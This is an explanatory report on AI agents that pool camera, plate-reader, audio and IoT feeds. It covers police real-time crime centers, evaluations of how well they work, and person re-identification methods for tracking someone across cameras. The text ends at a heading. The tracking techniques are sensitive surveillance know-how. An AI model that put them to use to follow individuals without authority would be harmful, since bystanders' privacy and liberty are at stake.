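# Risks of AI agents that combine many camera, audio and IoT feeds into one picture

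## What is a pooled sensor system, and what does an AI agent add?

A pooled sensor system is software that joins the feeds of many sensors, such as cameras, microphones and connected devices, so that people can search or watch them together. A feed is the stream of data from a single device. Cities, police forces, armies and companies run such systems, and developers have begun to add AI agents to them. An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over several steps by choosing and using tools, which here are searches and sensors. Most of the sensors are not new, but pooling them reduces the work needed to answer a question that draws on several feeds. An agent can then make decisions about where to look that people would otherwise make.

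### Separate systems

Most sensors in a city were installed for one purpose and have one owner. The transport department's cameras show queues at junctions. A shop's camera covers the till and the door and saves footage to a recorder in a back room. Automated license plate readers (ALPRs) are cameras that record license plates with the place and time. All of Seattle's patrol cars carry them, and they can scan thousands of plates an hour, according to Axios' *Seattle expands real-time surveillance tools* (2025). Microphones detect gunshots and other sounds. BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* explains that the police supplier Flock Safety describes its audio detector as "event-triggered", meaning that it sends alerts only for sounds the company has defined. The transit operator records card taps, and the electricity company keeps smart meter readings, which show how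 much power a home used in each interval.

Each of these is a siloed system, with its own database, users and rules, and nobody can search it together with the others. The rules can differ even inside one police department. Seattle's police told Axios that they delete plate data after 90 days. They may keep CCTV footage for 30 days but typically delete it after five, unless someone flags it as evidence.

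Separate sensor systems protect privacy, mostly by accident. Anyone who wants to reconstruct a stranger's day from six systems has to approach six owners and handle six formats before the shortest retention period runs out. The same difficulties hinder a search for a missing child. Seattle has removed much of this difficulty with a real-time crime center, a police control room that combines many feeds and records. Its live map shows 911 calls, officer locations, plate reads, CCTV and traffic cameras.

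### From feeds to records

A pooled system can help with a small task, such as finding a red van that left a car park at 14:10, only because it did most of the work of collecting and combining sensor data before anyone made the request.

A pooled sensor system has to connect feeds from different makes of device and put their times and locations on the same clock and map. If the car park's clock runs four minutes fast, a van recorded leaving at 14:10 really left at 14:06, and every later comparison that uses the recorded time contains the same error.

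Next, vision models detect objects in the video, audio models detect kinds of sound, and the software turns each detection into a record. For the van, the record might read "vehicle, van, red, camera 12 (north exit), 14:10:32, confidence 0.87, plate unread." These records are much smaller than the video, and a database can sort millions of them in moments. One industry standard for them is ONVIF's *Profile M*, a specification for cameras and the software that analyzes their output. It defines metadata for vehicles, license plates, human faces, human bodies and geolocation.

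The software also links records that belong together. If camera 12 saw a red van at 14:10 and camera 31 saw one at 14:15, the software may try to work out whether they were the same van. Cross-camera matching means deciding that two cameras saw the same person or vehicle, without knowing who it is. Engineers call this "re-identification", and *Multi Camera Connected Vision System with Multi View Analytics* (Munsif, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, uses the word in that sense. Privacy researchers use the same word for linking data without a name to a named person. Each can happen without the other. A system may match the van across forty cameras without revealing who drives it. If a camera reads the plate even once, someone can find the owner's name in the vehicle register without any matching. From here on, "cross-camera matching" covers the engineers' sense, and "re-identification"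 means only putting a name to nameless data.

Once the records exist, the system can answer queries, such as a search for all red vans in a district between 14:05 and 14:20. It can also run alerts, which are in effect standing queries that send a notice whenever a new record fits a rule the user has set. In both cases, the system has already recorded everyone else's vehicles by the time someone takes an interest in a particular van.

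### The levels of data fusion

Showing many feeds on one map is pooling. Data fusion goes further by combining measurements from several sensors into one estimate of what is happening. *On the use of information fusion techniques to improve information quality* (2025) quotes a widely used 1999 definition, which describes fusion as "combining data or information to estimate or predict entity states". Suppose a camera reports a red van, and a plate reader beside it reports a plate that belongs to a red van. Fusion software can merge the two reports into one vehicle with a position, a direction and a plate.

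The usual vocabulary for this comes from the JDL model, which takes its name from the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a former US defense committee. Llinas, Bowman and colleagues (2004), in *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II*, define Levels 0 to 3. White, in *Data Fusion Group Perspective*, a set of slides by the chair of the group behind the model, also lists a Level 4. Applied to the van, the levels look like this:

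| Level | What the software works out | The red van |
|---|---|---|
| 0, signal | Features in the raw data, such as pixels or pulses | A patch of red moves across the frame |
| 1, object | One thing: what it is, where it is, where it is heading | A red van leaves by the north exit at 14:10 |
| 2, situation | Relations among things | A gray car leaves just behind the van and takes the same turns |
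| 3, impact | What may follow, and for whom | The two vehicles may be heading for a warehouse |
| 4, process | Which data to collect next | Turn the camera at the next junction toward the ramp |

Llinas and colleagues point out that software need not take the levels in numerical order, and that one entity can be the subject of several levels at once. However, the evidence does get weaker toward Level 3. A camera can show that the gray car was behind the van, but the claim that the car was *following* the van is an inference, and the prediction about the warehouse is a guess.

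White graded the technology of the late 1990s along the same lines, rating Level 1 relatively mature, Levels 2 and 3 relatively immature, and Level 4 "very immature", with methods that came from experience with single sensors. The slides describe Level 4 as "adaptive data acquisition and processing" and class it as part of resource management, which means deciding what the sensors should do. An AI agent that picks its own cameras does much the same job. Language models have since given engineers a general-purpose way to attempt the upper levels, though how well they perform there is a separate question.

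### Watching, searching, delegating

In the oldest arrangement, software brings the camera feeds into one room and does little else, and a person watches the screens. An operator looking for the van must either spot it live at 14:10 or rewind the recordings camera by camera, guessing at each junction which way it turned. The system is limited by how much footage people can watch. NVIDIA's *How Vision AI Agents Work in Smart City Applications* (2026) is a sales page, but its claim that manual review cannot scale to thousands of streams is hard to dispute.

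Searching is different because the software has already processed the footage. The analyst types "red van", selects the district and a time range of 14:05 to 14:20, and gets, say, eleven clips. One shows the right exit. A plate reader two streets away recorded a plate at 14:12, and a search for that plate finds it again across the river at 14:31. Past footage is now quick to search, but the analyst still chooses every query and sees each result before deciding on the next. GeekWire's *It's a game changer* reports that Seattle's crime center works this way. Its Fusus software, from the police supplier Axon, accepts search terms such as "black Toyota" and flags possible matches for human review. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports that officers elsewhere have typed "person on skateboard" into Flock's FreeForm search.

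A user gives the agent a goal, such as finding the red van that left the car park at 14:10 and reporting where it went. The agent breaks this into steps, first looking up which cameras cover the exits and searching their records. It sends the best clips to a vision-language model, which takes images or video together with text and responds in text. The agent asks the model whether the van is red or orange and whether it has lettering on its side. It then discards sightings in places the van could not have reached in time, queries the plate readers on the remaining roads, perhaps turns a movable camera, and writes a report. If its operators have given it the means, it can also act, for instance by setting an alert on the plate or proposing that a dispatcher send a car.

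The agent runs on a simple loop, which *SCOPE* (Hindsbo, Ehsani and Mishra, 2026) describes for a single camera that can pan, tilt and zoom. The agent's state at step *t* is *S*ₜ = (*U*, *H*ₜ, *O*ₜ), where *U* is the user's request, which stays fixed, *H*ₜ is the history of the dialogue and tool calls so far, and *O*ₜ is the list of results the tools have returned. A language model, the planner, reads the state and either gives a final answer or calls a tool. The system adds the tool's result to the history and the list of results, and the loop repeats until the planner answers or reaches a cap on the number of steps. In one run on a real camera, a user asked the agent to pan right in 15-degree steps until at least six traffic cones were in view. The agent turned the camera, counted the cones, turned it again, and finished by reporting seven.

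The planner in this design works from text. A vision-language model analyzes the frame and returns a count, some lettering or a color, so if it mistakes an orange van for a red one, the planner receives "red" as fact. Hindsbo and colleagues tested 19 pairings of planner and vision-language model on 536 simulated tasks. They found that perception became the main bottleneck once the planner was good enough. Planners also made errors on the physical camera, where small edits to the prompt could make the agent pan left when instructed to pan right.

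*ARGOS* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests how much an agent's planning helps it find a person, using recordings of 1,273 people made by 16-camera networks in a factory and on a university campus. The agent starts with a vague witness statement and can question a simulated witness, filter people by clothing, and check candidates against a map of travel times between cameras. On tasks that depended on timing, the agent, using GPT-4o, picked out the right person 80.6% of the time. Accuracy fell to 31.0% without the travel-time check and to 11.4%, no better than guessing, without any tools. Without strategic planning, accuracy fell only to 76.9%, but the agent took about twice as many turns (7.7 instead of 3.9). Planning mattered more on tasks about place, where removing it reduced accuracy from 74.5% to 47.6%.

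Much of an agent's power therefore comes from the joined data and the tools it uses, and without a pooled system to query, it could do little. The test conditions were easier than real use, since the simulated witness never misremembers and the agent filters prepared labels instead of raw video. Kim and colleagues also note that city-scale networks remain untested. However, stronger models have come out since the tests.

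The same travel-time check can be applied to the van. Suppose a camera 3 km from the car park recorded red vans at 14:11, 14:15 and 14:52, and that the drive normally takes between four and twelve minutes. The 14:11 van would have had to average 180 km/h, so the agent rightly drops it. Under the rule in Kim and colleagues' benchmark, it would also drop the 14:52 van as too slow. If that was the right van and its driver had stopped for fuel, the agent would wrongly report the 14:15 van instead. An analyst could make the same mistake, but would have had all three clips on the screen.

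When a person delegates a search to an agent, the model rather than the person decides which sensors to consult, which candidates to rule out and when to stop. What the system searches may then differ from what the person asked for. If nothing turns up at 14:10, an agent may widen the window to half an hour and include orange vans as well. Both changes are sensible, but they bring more drivers under scrutiny because of one typed sentence. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (Han, Ning and colleagues, 2025) lists memory as one of the five parts of an agent, alongside perception, planning, action and learning. Memory can include outside databases that outlast a session, so an agent could keep the van's route and use it for a later, unrelated request.

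Developers can place limits outside the model. *CamAgent* (2026), an agent for wildlife cameras, is a harmless example. When asked what times animals are active, its language model returned a plan of eight tool calls. Before any call runs, ordinary software checks the tool names, arguments, privacy constraints and call budget. It can reject a call but cannot rewrite the plan.

Many deployed products are still search tools, even if their makers call them agents. NVIDIA applies the phrase "vision AI agents" to real-time alerts, alert verification, video summaries and plain-language search, and much of that needs no agent in the sense used here. A practical test is whether the software, rather than the user, chooses the second query. Flock's OS Investigate, which can query plate scans, police case files and dispatch logs together, comes closer to being an agent, but in August 2026 it was still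 in testing with a small group of agencies, according to The Next Web's *Flock’s new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (2026). Search tools may quickly become agents. ACLU's *Surveillance Profits and the Police* (2026) describes Axon, Flock and Motorola as approaching their goal of becoming operating systems for police departments. A department that already runs its searches on such a platform could get an agent through a software update, without buying new sensors.

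## Where do pooled systems run today, and what do they achieve?

The best-documented pooled systems belong to US police departments. New York City's police opened the first real-time crime center in 2005, according to an Axon product manager whose talk appears in Stanford Law School's *Charley Moore* (2026). *Do real-time crime centers improve case clearance?* (Arietti, 2023) cites a tally by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, of an estimated 80 US centers by 2020 and as many as 143 by 2023. Police Chief Magazine's *How to Launch a Successful Real-Time Crime Center* gives a trade association's count of more than 300. These totals depend on what counts as a center. Some are rooms full of screens, but the Axon manager said one can be as small as a laptop.

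### What US police have connected

Many centers now use Fusus, the Axon software behind Seattle's live map. Just over 100 agencies had it in 2024, and Axon says the number has more than doubled since, according to NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026). Fusus takes in video from body, dashboard and street cameras, along with 911 dispatch data and gunshot alerts. Axon (2024) also lists aircraft, covert cameras, building access systems and floor plans.

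Most of this equipment was already in place. Axon connects it with a palm-sized box called a core, which sits on the cameras' network. The core accepts video in a standard streaming format from many makes of camera, runs image analysis on it and sends it to Fusus. Users can then search for a blue car or a red shirt even in video from old cameras that have no AI of their own. The Axon manager said in February 2026 that Fusus did not offer face recognition.

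Cores also connect private cameras to the system. Axon gives each police customer a number of cores to hand out free to gas stations, convenience stores and other businesses. The owner signs an agreement that specifies when and where the police may view the video. Officers responding to a call can then open the feed immediately, whereas before they would have had to ask for a copy.

Some private cameras on police maps do not stream live, however. Orlando Police Department's *Privacy FAQs* explains that owners can register a camera so that police know where it is and can ask for footage after an incident, but this does not let police view the feed. Live streaming through Fusus is a separate choice. A total that counts both registered and streaming cameras therefore overstates how many cameras police can watch live.

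Police in Redmond, a suburb of Seattle, built such a system in stages. *Redmond Police secretly implemented AI mass surveillance* (Alvarez, 2026), a sharply critical article in a local outlet, traces the process through contracts and council papers. A December 2024 contract described Fusus as "video aggregation software". In September 2025 the police bought 177 terabytes of storage for a version with AI, and by mid-October their center was running. A July 2026 contract added storage and more AI subscriptions. By November 2026 the police had connected more than 115 cameras, with feeds from upgraded traffic cameras, and kept recordings for 30 days.

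Redmond's software can read license plates, search by description and run round-the-clock alerts for things such as a person in a blue coat. Axon calls these alerts Sentries. Alvarez calls them AI agents, but they only apply a fixed rule. A Sentry can still flag many people, because its rule applies to everyone in a blue coat. The police told the council in March 2026 that the camera upgrade added no new surveillance capability. Alvarez disputes this, saying the old cameras could not support plate reading or AI search.

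Officers or civilian analysts largely run these centers, and some agencies are beginning to automate parts of the operations, according to *Real-time crime centers are transforming policing* (2026) by the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), a membership organization for police leaders. PERF brought together about 35 officials from established centers in July 2026. Access is spreading beyond the control room. In Atlanta, for example, officers can use their center's tools through a phone app.

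### Axon, Flock and the move toward agents

According to the ACLU, Axon and Flock used to cooperate but split publicly in early 2025, with hostile letters from both chief executives. They now compete across much of the police market, and both sell plate readers, cameras, drones, 911 services and crime center software. Motorola Solutions, a third competitor, owns the plate reader company Vigilant and sells body cameras and dispatch services. The ACLU argues that the market favors concentration because a company with more customers holds more data, which it can use to promise better AI.

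A city can drop one of these companies without giving up the capability. In December 2026, Fresno's council approved a deal to replace Flock's plate readers with Axon's, despite objections from residents (Morano, 2026, *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents*). Redmond's council removed its Flock cameras over privacy concerns, but the city's police still have Fusus. Sacramento renewed its Axon contract in November 2026 for $17.7 million. The deal covers body cameras, AI video tools and drone detection, and the fire department also uses Axon's software (Wu, 2026, *Sacramento’s $17.7M Axon contract buys body cameras, AI video tools*).

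Axon's new product, Axon Vision, analyzes live camera feeds and notifies an operator, who can check nearby cameras before deciding what to do, according to the trade press report *Axon Introduces Three New AI Tools During Opening of Axon Week 2026* (2026). Axon says the software looks for predefined events such as fights, unauthorized access, medical emergencies and hazards. Its alerts can prompt operators to check a feed they had no prior reason to search.

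Flock's Night Shift comes closer to an agent, at least as the company presents it. Police1 reported that Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, introduced it at a police chiefs' conference in Denver. Officers type requests in plain language, and Night Shift scans the data in Nova, Flock's analytics platform. In Langley's example, a user investigating armored truck robberies could search every camera in the city, identify cars tailing the trucks, check police records for prior arrests and notify someone, "all in under a minute". If Night Shift can do all this from a single request, it chooses its own second query and is an agent in the sense used here.

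Langley also said that a person can retrace every step Night Shift takes. These claims come from a product launch, and outsiders have trouble checking Flock's products. The ACLU notes that Flock has been able to prevent the security research company IPVM from testing its cameras because it controls them through the cloud. Speed is also easier to demonstrate than accuracy. A car that stays behind an armored truck for several blocks may belong to a robber or a commuter, and a demonstration does not show how often the software wrongly picks the commuter.

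An alert from a Flock camera can also automatically launch the company's Alpha drone, which follows vehicles and streams video to officers. The system can therefore go from reading a plate to pursuing a car without an analyst connecting the two steps.

### Systems outside the United States

Axon also has customers abroad. In a company video, a representative of the Bahamas police describes a 2024 shooting in which a gunshot detector raised an alert in Fusus. Operators opened the cameras within a mile of the shooting and saw a white Honda run a red light behind the victim's vehicle. They got its plate and sent a photo of the car to patrols, and police had a suspect in custody within an hour or two.

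City governments run some of the largest programs elsewhere, and these cover more than policing. São Paulo's Smart Sampa links municipal and private cameras and compares faces with lists of wanted and missing people. In China, the city of Hangzhou and the technology company Alibaba announced City Brain in 2016. It began with traffic management, using road data to adjust traffic lights. Alibaba has reported faster traffic and quicker ambulance journeys, but a supplier's own figures are weak evidence. India's national Smart Cities Mission, which began in 2015, set up command centers in its 100 cities. These link traffic cameras with services such as street lighting, water and waste collection.

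### What police say they gain

The main argument for pooling is that it saves time in urgent cases. Benjamin Weir, a police captain in Oklahoma City, told NPR that analysts could work with 40 different systems, but that this slows them down. Quincy Whitner, a lieutenant in Greenville County, South Carolina, said that Fusus helped find a man who had shot an officer and fled. The department combined city surveillance footage with license plate data instead of having to look for each separately.

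A case from Scottsdale, Arizona, shows what combining feeds adds. In February 2024 a man stabbed two women in nearby cities and drove off in a stolen vehicle. Plate readers picked up the vehicle as it entered Scottsdale, and staff at the crime center turned traffic cameras to find it. Once it was in a mall parking lot, they used the mall's own cameras and a drone to direct officers to the man. Each sensor narrowed the area the next had to cover. A plate reader alone would have shown that he was in the city, but not where to look for him at the mall.

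An Atlanta officer also used the center's phone app to find a missing 74-year-old with dementia. In Tempe, Arizona, an assistant police chief said the city's center helps the department avoid sending officers to calls that do not need them (PERF, 2026).

Such accounts show that pooling can help, but police and suppliers choose which cases to tell. They have less reason to publicize searches that found nothing, or arrests that ordinary police work would soon have produced anyway. The officials at PERF's meeting agreed that they had many anecdotes but that a center's effect on crime was difficult to evaluate rigorously. Arietti summarizes a survey of 44 agencies with crime centers, in which fewer than half reported documenting the centers' impact.

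When departments do publish numbers, they often compare one period with another. San Francisco's police linked their center to more than 500 arrests and to a 20% fall in crime between January and early April 2025, compared with the same months of 2024, according to Police1's *SFPD’s Real Time Investigation Center credited for 20% drop in crime*. Crime was falling in many US cities at the time, including some that had opened no new center, so the comparison cannot show how much the center contributed.

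Las Vegas police report a more direct measure, response time. They say that gunshot detection, run through their crime center, cut the response time to shootings from six minutes to two. Four minutes can determine whether someone who is bleeding survives. However, much of the gain may come from the detector itself, which reports a shot before anyone has called 911. A detector connected only to the dispatcher, and not pooled with other feeds, might save nearly as much time. Response times also don't show whether more victims survived.

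### Evaluations with a comparison group

Chicago offers a better test because its police opened crime centers, called Strategic Decision Support Centers, in 20 of the city's districts at different times between January 2017 and February 2019. Each center combined street cameras, gunshot detection, crime maps and police databases, and had a staff of two officers, a supervisor and a civilian analyst. The rooms and technology cost about $10.6 million, plus $600,000 a year.

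Researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research organization, used a difference-in-differences design, which compared the change in crime in districts that had gained a center with the change in districts that did not yet have one. If burglary fell by 20% in the first group and by 10% in the second, for example, they would attribute roughly the extra 10 percentage points to the centers. RAND estimated that the centers reduced crime by 3% to 17%, depending on the type. In a district with a center, robbery could be expected to fall by 14.8%, burglary by 12.9% and battery by 4.1%, according to Route Fifty's *How tech helps Chicago keep a lid on crime* (2019).

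These effects are large, but some of the improvement may have come from the centers' new daily briefings, at which officers discussed crime patterns and decided where to go, rather than from the technology. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Strategic Decision Support Centers* describes the program, which the Crime Lab helped set up, as a reform of police management.

The program's timing also makes its effect hard to judge. It was a response to a rise of about 60% in Chicago's murders in 2016, and it targeted some of the worst-affected communities. Crime often falls back toward its usual level after a sudden rise. If crime had risen most in the districts that received the first centers, some of the later fall would have happened anyway, and a comparison with districts where crime had risen less would wrongly credit that part to the centers.

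Arietti asked the narrower question of whether the centers helped police solve cases. The study covers 23 districts over 84 months, from 2013 to 2019, and measures how many crimes police cleared. Police usually clear a crime by arresting and charging someone. They can also clear it "by exception" when they have enough evidence for an arrest but cannot make one, for instance because the suspect is dead. Arietti's model accounts for seasons, years, neighborhood conditions, gunshot detectors and the number of cameras.

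| Crimes | Average share cleared | Estimated relative increase with a center | What this would mean | Significant without cases cleared by exception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent | about 40% | 5% | 40% becomes 42% | No |
| Property | about 16.5% | 12% | 16.5% becomes 18.5% | No |
| Overall, including drug and weapons offenses | about 34% | 11% | 34% becomes about 38% | Yes |

The increases are modest in absolute terms. In an average district with about 448 property crimes a month, a center would help clear about nine more. The results for violent and property crime are also fragile, since neither remained statistically significant when Arietti left out cases cleared by exception. The violent crime result also lost significance when the model accounted for neighborhood conditions differently.

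The overall result held up better, but it is harder to interpret. Besides violent and property crime, it covers offenses such as drug dealing and illegal gun possession, which police often discover while arresting someone. Arietti's averages imply that police cleared about 91% of these other offenses. Cameras could therefore raise the overall clearance rate by leading officers to make more drug and gun arrests, which the city may value, without helping police solve more burglaries.

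Other features of the study may have hidden part of the effect. A camera in a district with a center can help solve a crime in a neighboring district without one, which makes the measured difference between the districts too small. Arietti's data also included too few homicides and gun crimes to analyze separately, and these are the cases police cite most often when defending the centers.

More sensors did not always coincide with higher clearance rates. In months when a district had gunshot detection, its clearance rate for violent crime was about 7% lower, after controlling for the other factors in the model. The detectors probably did not cause this, since police tend to put them where shootings are common and witnesses are reluctant. The number of cameras made no significant difference, but it changed little within each district during the study, so an effect would have been hard to detect.

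A study in Miami compared individual cases and found a larger effect. Guerette and Przeszlowski (2023) examined 648 violent crimes where the city's crime center had helped police and a control group where it had not. The odds of clearing a case were 66% higher with the center's help, Arietti reports, though police did not clear those cases any faster. If police normally cleared 40% of violent crimes, as in Chicago, a 66% increase in the odds would raise the clearance rate to about 53%.

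The Miami result is hard to interpret because the center's help was not assigned at random. Analysts can help most when a camera was nearby or a witness saw part of a license plate, and those cases are easier to solve even without the center. Controlling for crime type and neighborhood removes only some of this difference. The Chicago study avoids the problem by counting every case in a district, whether or not the center worked on it. Its smaller estimate is probably the better guide to what a whole city would gain.

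There is still little evidence on whether pooled systems help solve the most serious crimes. In 2019 Chicago began opening Area Technology Centers, where specialists collect and prepare video for homicide and shooting investigations. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *More and better video evidence for police investigations of shootings* (2025) found that detectives widely adopted the centers and that much more video entered investigations. Prosecutors came to expect video in homicide cases. It is unknown whether the centers helped solve more homicides, because the pilot period had too few cases to measure an effect precisely.

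Research on the separate technologies helps explain where a benefit might come from. Arietti's review cites a 2019 study by Koper and Lum, who found that plate readers improved clearance rates for car theft and robbery. The readers are well suited to car theft because the plate identifies the stolen car. Koper and Lum added that departments may need to combine the readers with other technologies and policies to get this benefit. Studies of street cameras have found modest gains, mainly for theft and other property crime, though some have found none. Results for gunshot detection are mixed.

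Clearance rates rose significantly in Milwaukee and Phoenix after police set up gun intelligence centers, which combine ballistic imaging, firearms tracing and gunshot detection. This supports combining tools, but the centers join records about guns and shell casings, so they are only a partial guide to what happens when police join cameras that record everyone.

All of this research concerns human analysts, and Chicago's crime center data end in 2019, before police could search with language models. An agent might make the same feeds more useful by working through footage that analysts never have time to open. It might also send officers after more weak leads, which would use up the time it saved. The older studies cannot show which effect would be larger.

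Newer figures come from Seattle, whose center opened in spring 2025. It has 62 CCTV cameras in three areas and is staffed 19 hours a day. The Seattle Police Department analyzed 220,000 responses to 911 calls and concluded in *New Analysis* (2026) that working with the center's analysts triples the odds of an arrest. The department also states the result as "three times more likely", which is a stronger claim. If officers made an arrest on 10% of calls without the analysts, tripling the odds would raise that to 25%, not the 30% that "three times more likely" implies.

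Both figures are much larger than the effects in Chicago, and the way cases reach the analysts may explain much of the gap. Analysts are more likely to join a call when a crime is serious, a suspect is still nearby or a camera covers the street, all of which also make an arrest more likely. The department did not explain in its announcement how it had allowed for this. Seattle City Council's *Councilmember Kettle criticizes CCTV camera 'pause' as unjustified* (2026) gives the city's count of 561 violent crimes that the center had "helped solve" by the end of February 2026. That count has a similar weakness, since it includes cases that detectives might have solved anyway.

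The department's example shows how one use of a camera can lead to another. On February 24, 2026, an analyst checking on a person who had reportedly overdosed noticed a man nearby whose clothes matched those of a suspect in a bar assault two weeks earlier. Officers confirmed the match and arrested the man within an hour. Pooled systems are attractive because the same cameras can serve a medical emergency and a criminal investigation, but this also means that a call for medical help can expose bystanders to a police search.

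A more independent evaluation may come from a University of Pennsylvania team led by Anthony Braga and Lisa Barao, which Seattle's inspector general hired to study the center, the cameras and the plate readers (City of Seattle, 2025). In fall 2025, before the evaluation was complete, the city decided to extend the cameras to three more neighborhoods. Mayor Katie Wilson later paused the expansion pending a privacy audit and stronger policies, The Seattle Medium reported. Councilmember Kettle called the pause unjustified and wanted the new cameras running in time for the 2026 World Cup.

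## How does an agent follow one person or vehicle across thousands of sensors?

An agent can follow someone through a pooled system by starting from one sighting, working out which cameras the person could pass next, searching those, and repeating the process from each new sighting. Each move from one sighting to the next is a hand-off, which requires knowing where to look and having software that can recognize the person on another camera. Recognition gets no harder as a city adds cameras, provided that the agent searches only the few the person could pass next.

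### From an image to a list of candidates

Suppose a woman in a green coat walks past camera 7 as she leaves a station. Software first detects the people in the frame and cuts out an image of each one. A neural network then turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that together describe how the person looks, though no single number stands for "green coat". *Separating Protocol Effects from Spatio-Temporal Evidence in Person Re-Identification Re-Ranking* (Fauzan, Doan and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that produces 2,048 numbers per image. The distance between two embeddings should be small if the images show the same person and large if they show different people.

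The network learns this from labeled images of people who passed several cameras. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Person Re-ID in 2025*, describes a common training method that uses three images at a time: a starting image *a*, another image *p* of the same person, and an image *n* of someone else. The training penalty is

max(0, *d*(*a*, *p*) − *d*(*a*, *n*) + *α*),

where *d* is the distance between two embeddings and *α* is a safety margin. If two images of the woman are 0.4 apart, a stranger is 0.5 away and the margin is 0.3, the penalty is 0.2. Training then adjusts the network to pull the woman's two images together and push the stranger away. The penalty reaches zero once the stranger is farther away than the second image of the woman by at least the margin.

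To find a person again, the software compares her embedding with the embeddings of images in the gallery, the set of images from other cameras. It sorts the gallery by similarity and returns the few closest matches.

A system that ranks images by their similarity to the person it is following always returns a top match, even if that person appears on no camera. It therefore needs a similarity threshold below which it reports no match. A stricter threshold reduces the number of strangers it mistakes for that person but makes it lose the person more often. The usual benchmarks don't test this because the right person is always among the images searched.

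### How often the match is right

Researchers mainly report two scores. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the top result shows the right person. Mean average precision (mAP) is stricter, because it also measures whether the person's other images appear near the top. If the gallery holds two images of the woman and the software ranks them first and tenth, the search counts as a full success for rank-1, but its average precision is only (1/1 + 2/10) / 2 = 0.6.

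Matching methods score high on familiar test images. The method in *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) reached a rank-1 accuracy of 96.5% on Market-1501, the best-known benchmark, which has 1,501 people filmed by six cameras at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It reached 86.8% on MSMT17, which has 4,101 people, 15 cameras and varied weather. Good matching also takes little computing power. Fauzan and colleagues got 94.3% on Market-1501 with a standard network they trained in about 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

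The scores fall when the cameras change. Balasubramanian, who works at a computer vision company, tested 11 models on nine datasets. The strongest overall, CLIP-ReID, had trained on MSMT17. These are some of its scores:

| Dataset | What it shows | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| MSMT17 | The cameras it trained on | 66.2% |
| DukeMTMC-reID | A US university campus | 58.3% |
| Market-1501 | A Chinese university campus | 50.6% |
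| GRID | An underground station, in poor light and low resolution | 38.6% |
| IUSReID | Partly hidden people and unusual angles | 13.9% |
| CelebReID | Press and street photographs of celebrities | 7.9% |

The likely reason is that a network learns details specific to its training cameras along with people's appearance. A background or angle of light may help it tell people apart on one campus but not in a subway station. Engineers often try to correct the ranking of possible matches by sorting it a second time, but *Multimodal LLM-Empowered Re-Ranking for Generalizable Person Re-Identification* (2026) reports that the standard methods also perform worse in new places. A city therefore learns little from a supplier's benchmark score until someone repeats the test on the city's own cameras.

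Clothing may also partly explain the low score on IUSReID. The title of the paper that introduced the dataset calls it a benchmark for people "in modest attire". A network that relies heavily on clothes will have more trouble telling apart people who dress alike, so it will mismatch them more often. This dataset alone cannot show whether clothing lowered the score, because its images are also difficult in other ways.

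Crowds make a person harder to follow because people block the camera's view of one another, so an embedding may describe one person's shoulder and another person's bag. A crowd also contains more people who look alike. In one failed search that Fauzan and colleagues show, the top result was a stranger in similar gray clothes. Pooling feeds can help because a second camera may have a clear view of someone whom the first sees only in part. Munsif and colleagues count this among the main advantages of connected cameras.

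Clothes matter even more over longer periods. In *MINER*, Nir, Strugo and Shamir (2026) trained a network to ignore clothes. On PRCC, a dataset of 221 people with two outfits each, its rank-1 accuracy was 100% when people wore the same clothes and about 74% when they had changed. On LTCC, which has 152 people, it was 93.8% when the images searched could include the same outfit and about 60% when they could not. These are among the best results so far, but the datasets are small, and PRCC comes from only three cameras (*Two-Stage Prompt Learning*, 2026). It is therefore much easier to follow someone through an afternoon than to find them again the next week, unless a license plate, a phone or a face connects the two days.

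### Narrowing the search by place and time

Suppose the district's cameras show 5,000 people when the woman should reappear, and the software wrongly accepts 1% of strangers. Comparing her with everyone would produce about 50 wrong candidates. If she could have reached only three cameras by then, and those show 60 people, the expected number drops to 0.6. There is still a 45% chance of at least one wrong candidate, but the agent can examine one or two images closely, which it could hardly do with 50 at every step.

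The agent can also use the map more gradually, by giving nearby cameras more weight. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *CityGuard*, a matching system that also adds noise to embeddings to protect privacy, measure how closely two cameras are related by

*A* = exp(−*r*² / 2*σ*²),

where *r* is the distance between them and *σ* sets how quickly the weight falls. With *σ* at 5 meters, cameras 5 meters apart get a weight of 0.61 and cameras 15 meters apart get 0.01. The camera positions need not be exact. Accuracy stayed stable in their tests when the positions were off by less than half a meter, although an ordinary GPS reading in a city can be off by much more.

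Time needs more care, because a short gap between two sightings is not always informative. If 80% of people who leave camera 7 reach camera 8 within a minute, that looks like a useful clue. But if 80% of the strangers on camera 8 also happen to appear within that minute, the clue is worthless. The right measure is a likelihood ratio:

how common this gap is between sightings of the same person ÷ how common it is between all pairs of sightings.

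Fauzan and colleagues started from a student project that used only the numerator of this ratio. They tested how often each version scored a true pair above a false one, where guessing would give 50%. The numerator alone did so 56% of the time, and the full ratio 84%.

In one set of training data, about one in 600 pairs of images from different cameras showed the same person. Among pairs taken no more than 800 frames apart, the share rose to roughly one in 20 to 30. Timing can therefore rule out most of the wrong candidates, but an agent has to compare appearance to find the true match among the rest.

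Using appearance, place and time together raised rank-1 accuracy from 94.3% to 98.4%. About half of this gain came from the way the test is scored. Market-1501 never counts an image from the starting camera as a right answer, so a rule that moves all such images down the list raises the score without improving recognition. On a real street, the same rule would sometimes rank correct matches too low, because people turn around and walk back past the same camera.

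The other half of the gain appears to be real, since it disappeared when Fauzan and colleagues shuffled the times the software learned from. In one run of 3,368 searches, the combined method corrected the top result 140 times and spoiled it four times. In one of the spoiled searches, a different person had passed another camera 600 frames after the target, and that timing fit well enough to move the stranger to first place. Without the same-camera rule, timing also slightly hurt searches for people whose other sightings were all far away in time, so the software could lose the woman if she stopped for lunch, just as it could lose the van after a stop for fuel.

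Timing helped most when the network was poor at judging appearance, so it could be especially valuable in new places. But the agent would first need to know how long people take to get between cameras there. Fauzan and colleagues learned these travel times from the same six cameras and recording session they used for the test.

### Ten hand-offs in a row

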